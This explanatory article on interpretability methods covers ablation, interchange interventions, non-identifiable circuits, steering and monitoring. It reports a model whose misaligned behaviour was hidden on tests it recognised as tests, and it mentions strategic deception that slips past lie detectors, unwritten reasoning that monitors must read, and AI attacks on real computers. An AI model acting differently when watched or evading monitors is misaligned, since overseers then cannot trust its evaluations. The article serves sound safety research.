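A component is sufficient if switching it on produces the behaviour, and necessary if switching it off removes the behaviour. In this network each unit is sufficient and neither is necessary. Ablating p therefore has zero effect, while activating it produces a refusal every time. Both measurements are correct, but a researcher who only ablates p may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it, and one who only activates p may wrongly conclude that it is the refusal mechanism.

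If the network refused only when both units were 1, the results would be reversed. Ablating either unit would stop the refusals, and activating one alone would do nothing. Yet without interventions the two networks refuse exactly the same requests. Joshi and colleagues therefore support testing both sufficiency and necessity. To test sufficiency, a researcher copies an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't. Copying in the other direction tests necessity.

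Both tests together still can't detect a backup. If p copies x as before, but q is 1 only when x is 1 and p is 0, the last column of the table stays the same, and so does the outcome of every other way of setting p and q to 0 or 1. However, on an ordinary harmful request, q is now 0 and plays no part in the refusal. Distinguishing this network from the first requires reading q during an undisturbed run.

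Real networks also compensate for damage. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work on the "hydra effect", in which redundant pathways make up for an ablation and behaviour doesn't change. Finding those pathways can take a long search, since twenty candidate components form 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. Testing every pair can still miss them, because if three components are each sufficient, ablating any two changes nothing. A single ablation shows whether one component was necessary on one prompt. To call that component *the* mechanism, a researcher also has to rule out the alternatives, which Joshi and colleagues treat as a separate requirement.

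### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that a computer could enumerate candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation consists of an algorithm built from logic gates and a location in the network for each gate. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

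They ran two searches, one starting from the network and the other from the algorithm. In the first, they isolated every possible subnetwork, called a circuit, and ran it by itself. They found that 85 circuits still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, 45,543 in all. In the second, they took two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to test which groups of neurons held the intermediate values. For the two algorithms combined, 159 ways of matching these values to groups of neurons passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

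The same activations can fit several interpretations of what a neuron computes, depending on the threshold for "true". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 for the inputs (0, 0), 0.4 for (0, 1), 0.6 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). If everything above 0.2 counts as "true", the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 0.5 it copies the first input, and with a threshold of 0.8 it computes AND.

The figure of 45,543 is high partly because the criterion is lenient, since matching activations to gates involves no intervention on the neurons. It probably also includes circuits that differ by only one connection. The 159 placements are more worrying because each passed the kind of test researchers use to confirm a mechanism.

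The number of circuit readings and placements grew quickly with network size. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median network had 38 circuit readings and 8 placements. With five, it had 910,000 and 3,700, excluding networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the counts, up to about four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either, since in the toy network with two paths, p alone and q alone are equally simple.

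Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that language models differ drastically from all these networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why it would.

### Flexible maps can fit random networks

In an interchange intervention, researchers usually copy an activation's position along a direction or within a flat subspace. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without this restriction. They transform the activation h with an invertible function φ, replace some coordinates of the result with those from the source run, and transform back:

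h(new) = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the chosen coordinates taken from the source run).

They prove that, under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some φ matches the two perfectly. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation. The first allows φ to distinguish all inputs. After the swap, the mixed coordinates need not correspond to any natural activation, so φ⁻¹ can map them to whichever activation produces the output the algorithm requires. The map then acts like a lookup table, so a perfect score is little evidence about the network.

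The test used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the names appear. In Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task, a flexible map reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely and was nearly perfect only when training was complete.

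Testing on new material can expose such a map. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Linear maps are safer, but they sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, which suggests that they too can supply part of the solution. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear maps in this case but say they can't justify the preference formally. Ordinary probes and steering vectors are linear, so the theorem does not make them meaningless. But using them assumes that the model stores the concept along a straight direction.

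*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification means that the evidence constrains the explanation too little, so many explanations fit equally well. Probes are prone to it, and a flexible φ is an extreme case. The remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example only linear maps. Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour, as the two-path network does. Restricting the explanations does not help with that. The remedy is to run more tests on the network, such as ablating p and q together.

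### The pragmatic view

Not everyone thinks the mechanism has to be unique. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now judge methods by proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for goals that nobody can test directly, such as keeping future models from behaving differently when tested. Part of their argument is that probes built on sparse-autoencoder features mostly did not hold up better on new kinds of data, though the team had expected them to. They say they learned more from proxy tasks than from measuring how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations. They also list self-repair, the compensation described above, among the reasons complete reverse engineering still seems far off.

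Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because it had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model, but Nanda and colleagues conclude that it was enough.

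The intervention was enough to show that the 0% could not be taken at face value. Whether 8% is close to the rate in real use depends on how subtracting the vector affected the model. It may have kept the model from recognising the test and so revealed its ordinary behaviour, or it may have made the model less careful in general. Either effect would raise the rate. To distinguish them, a researcher could subtract the same vector on prompts that the model already treats as real use. The first explanation predicts little change on these prompts, while the second predicts more misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out side effects a core difficulty of such projects.

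Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also work on the proxy but fail on the real goal. For example, several lie detectors that did well on role-played falsehoods ranked answers backwards when truth and obedience conflicted. Joshi and colleagues, too, cite the failure of sparse-autoencoder probes on new data, which they consider predictable because the training data had not determined which features should carry over.

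The two sides are closer in practice than this exchange suggests. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark while catching only explicit admissions and missing strategic deception. They tell researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the goal and to test on different data, which is one way to rule out rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues do not require a unique explanation for every purpose, but they want researchers to state beforehand which assumption lets a result carry over to a new setting. The case for stating it is strongest when the goal concerns future models, because nobody can run the decisive test yet. But the theorems that guarantee identifiability also rest on assumptions, such as that each concept varies separately in the data, and these may be just as hard to check.

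Anthropic has moved in the same direction as DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it has turned towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it out, which makes the need for monitors that read activations more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real people's computers.

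The update is evidence of what a leading team considers worth doing now, but it does not settle whether full understanding is possible. According to Lindsey, the investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which factors in the context drove its decision. The second is a causal question about a single case, so the update is not a retreat from causal claims.

### Which use needs which claim?

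| Use | Claim it needs | Suitable evidence | What can stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| monitoring | the score predicts the behaviour on the data the monitor will meet | labelled cases from new sources, some with target and nuisance in conflict | whether the model uses the direction |
| steering | the vector has the desired effect on the intended prompts | paired runs, with side effects counted | whether the model normally works this way |
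| auditing, to explain an incident | without this factor, the model would have acted differently in this run | reruns without the factor, alone and together with possible backups | how the rest of the model works |
| auditing, to rule a behaviour out | no remaining path produces it | joint ablations and determined attempts to elicit it | how each blocked path worked |
| scientific explanation | the proposed mechanism fits where its rivals fail | interventions and new inputs on which the rivals disagree | differences that no available test can reveal |

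A monitor can work even when much about a model's internals is ambiguous. Suppose a method describes activations by two coordinates, a = T + N and b = T − N, where T is the target and N a nuisance. A linear probe recovers the target exactly as (a + b)/2. But the same description is misleading for steering, because raising a by 1 while holding b fixed raises both T and N by 0.5. More generally, Joshi and colleagues point out that a classifier works under any invertible linear mixing of the coordinates, while steering requires identifying the concept's subspace and editing a particular fact requires identifying the individual elements.

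A steering claim also has to name the prompts it covers. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure a concept by the total probability π of the words that express it. For a small push, they show that

change in π ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment.

Capacity is how strongly the push moves the model's scores for possible next words. Responsiveness equals √(π(1 − π)), and alignment is the correlation between the changes in score and the concept's words. Responsiveness is 0.5 at π = 0.5 but 0.01 at π = 0.0001, so the same push has a fiftieth of the effect if the other factors are equal. Across 50 concepts and four families of models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, and poor alignment could reverse it. An intervention that has no effect on one set of prompts may therefore work on another, even if the model has no backup.

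The same study shows that steering performance can change substantially while monitoring accuracy changes little. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that the model's output is sensitive to, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and concept detection became only 3% less accurate.

Audits need stronger claims, and how strong depends on the question. To show that a model *can* do something harmful, an auditor needs to find only one sufficient path, which a single successful intervention or prompt may reveal. To show that it can't, the auditor has to consider every path. If either p or q in the toy network could trigger a harmful action instead of a refusal, removing p alone would not prevent it. Explaining an incident falls between these two cases. If p and q were each sufficient for an action and both were active, the action would still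 occur in a rerun with either one removed, and an auditor who ran only those tests would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible.

Non-identifiability matters most in scientific explanation, which makes the largest claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that survives their tests instead of choosing one arbitrarily. In the toy network, a researcher who tried every setting of p and q but never read q in an undisturbed run would report that each unit alone is sufficient for refusal, and that q is either a second active path or a backup.
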